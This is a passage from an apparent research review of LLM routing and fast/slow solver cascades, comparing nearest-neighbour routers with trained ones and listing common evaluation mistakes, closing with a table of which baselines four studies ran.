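*Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) reports that nearest-neighbour routing consistently matched or beat more complex routers on text and image questions and was 13 to 14 times faster at choosing a model. On questions unlike the stored ones, it lost 2.63 points, while the complex routers lost 6.67. *The Routing Plateau* compares the method with 11 trained routers on five benchmarks and finds it among the best on all five. Training improved the routers' ability to rank the models for a given question by at most 0.006. The trained routers also had no clear advantage on hard questions, where finer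 judgement ought to matter most.

Li and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Avengers, one of the leading routers they compared, groups similar questions into clusters and needs no neural network training. A version that also considers price cost less than nearly every other router or single model of equal accuracy.

The nearest-neighbour router's rank in RouterArena, eleventh of twelve for accuracy and cost, seems to contradict this, but it reflects the models the router could choose from more than its method. The router chose among RouterBench's models from 2023, while some other routers could use much newer ones. A small neural network with the same training data and models came tenth.

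Anyone who proposes a trained router should include nearest neighbours among the baselines, since it takes little work and has beaten many of the alternatives. It probably does well because the words of a question mostly reveal its subject, and similarity captures that well enough. It should do worse on rare questions with few close matches, and *Rethinking Predictive Modeling* names these as a case where a complex router may be justified.

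### Where do tests go wrong?

The most common mistake is choosing the threshold on the test questions. Suppose a tester tries ten settings on 100 questions, and each has a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 77% by luck. Neighbouring thresholds make mostly the same errors, so the real bias is smaller, but it still favours the router. Li and colleagues' headline measures have this bias because they use whichever router setting scored best on the test questions. Their best single model is also chosen by its test score, but this offsets only part of the bias, since a router usually has more settings than there are models to choose from.

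A system can score much higher on the questions used to choose it than on new ones. Bailo's trained model doomGemma scored 96% on the questions he had used to decide which stage of its training to keep, and 86% on questions from new games. For his routing result, he split the 42 games in half at random 500 times, each time choosing the fast solver and the deferral rate on one half and measuring the gain on the other. With stored answers, this takes no extra model calls, so there is no reason to skip it.

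*Counting correlated steps as independent* makes results look more certain than they are. Bailo's 600 command questions came from 42 games, and questions from the same game resemble each other. If the questions were independent, the 95% interval around the base Laya's 56% would run from about 52% to 60%. Resampling whole games gives an interval of 45% to 66%, so the 600 questions carry about as much information as 86 independent ones. Labiosa and Hanna tested each controller on 9,000 episodes, but each environment had only 20 tasks by default. Their narrow intervals measure variation between training runs, but not how results would change on a new set of mazes.

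Too few runs can make a finding impossible to establish. With three games per version, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. Two of these separate the versions completely, one in each direction, so chance alone would produce a complete separation 10% of the time. Bailo's live comparisons therefore can't pass the usual 5% test, and he reports them as descriptions of behaviour. SOFAI-LM was tested on many problems, but with one fixed random seed and a temperature of 0, so an experimenter would have to vary something else, such as the wording of the prompt, to find out how stable the result is.

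Comparing systems problem by problem on the same test set lets a small test detect smaller differences. Suppose two controllers each attempt the same 400 tasks and both succeed on about 80%. Their results differ on 40 tasks, of which the first controller solves 28 and the second solves 12. The first controller's lead of 4 percentage points is only 1.4 standard errors if the two success rates are treated as separate samples, but 2.5 if only the 40 tasks where the results differ are counted. Stored solver answers allow this comparison without running the solvers again.

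A weak slow solver, like the small reasoning models in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, makes almost any cascade look good. A tester should include the strongest slow solver that users could afford and check that its settings are fair. Gemma 4's score rose from 50% to 61% when Bailo let it skip reasoning on the questions where it had run out of tokens.

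Offline scores can fail to predict live behaviour, because the agent's own choices determine which situations it faces. Each stored step in the first part of TwinRouterBench comes from another model's run. A router that had chosen a cheaper model three steps earlier would probably have reached a different step. The second part avoids this problem by running each task in full, which is slower and more expensive.

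The scoring rule can also mark good decisions as wrong. The rule-based expert that graded Bailo's questions never counts "explore" as a correct command, but in live play the agent often needed to explore. In most versions, Qwen3.6 recommended exploring more often than any other command. Its answers were also too long for live play. In the offline test, it wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per decision, far too many for a game that needs a command every half second. A good offline score is therefore a reason to run the live test, but it can't replace it.

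### Which baselines did the four main studies run?

The table applies the list of baselines to four studies from earlier sections: the 2025 grid experiment by Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, SOFAI-LM, Bailo's System Switch, and Labiosa and Hanna's *When to Plan*. System Switch has two columns because its offline and live tests used different baselines. The baseline that gives the slow solver the system's checker applies only to SOFAI-LM. The other systems are marked "not applicable" because they have no checker to share. Random deferral would be the easiest missing baseline to add to the grid experiment, because the code is public and the slow solver's share of the moves is already known.

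| Baseline | SOFAI grid | SOFAI-LM | System Switch, offline | System Switch, live | When to Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | Yes, five versions | Yes, with and without retries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always slow | Yes | Yes, one attempt | Yes | No | Yes, three plan lengths |
| Random deferral at the same rate | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed rule behind the same trigger | No | No | No | Yes | No |
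| Perfect selector | No | No | Yes, for one fast solver | No | No |
| Slow solver with the same checker and retries | Not applicable | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
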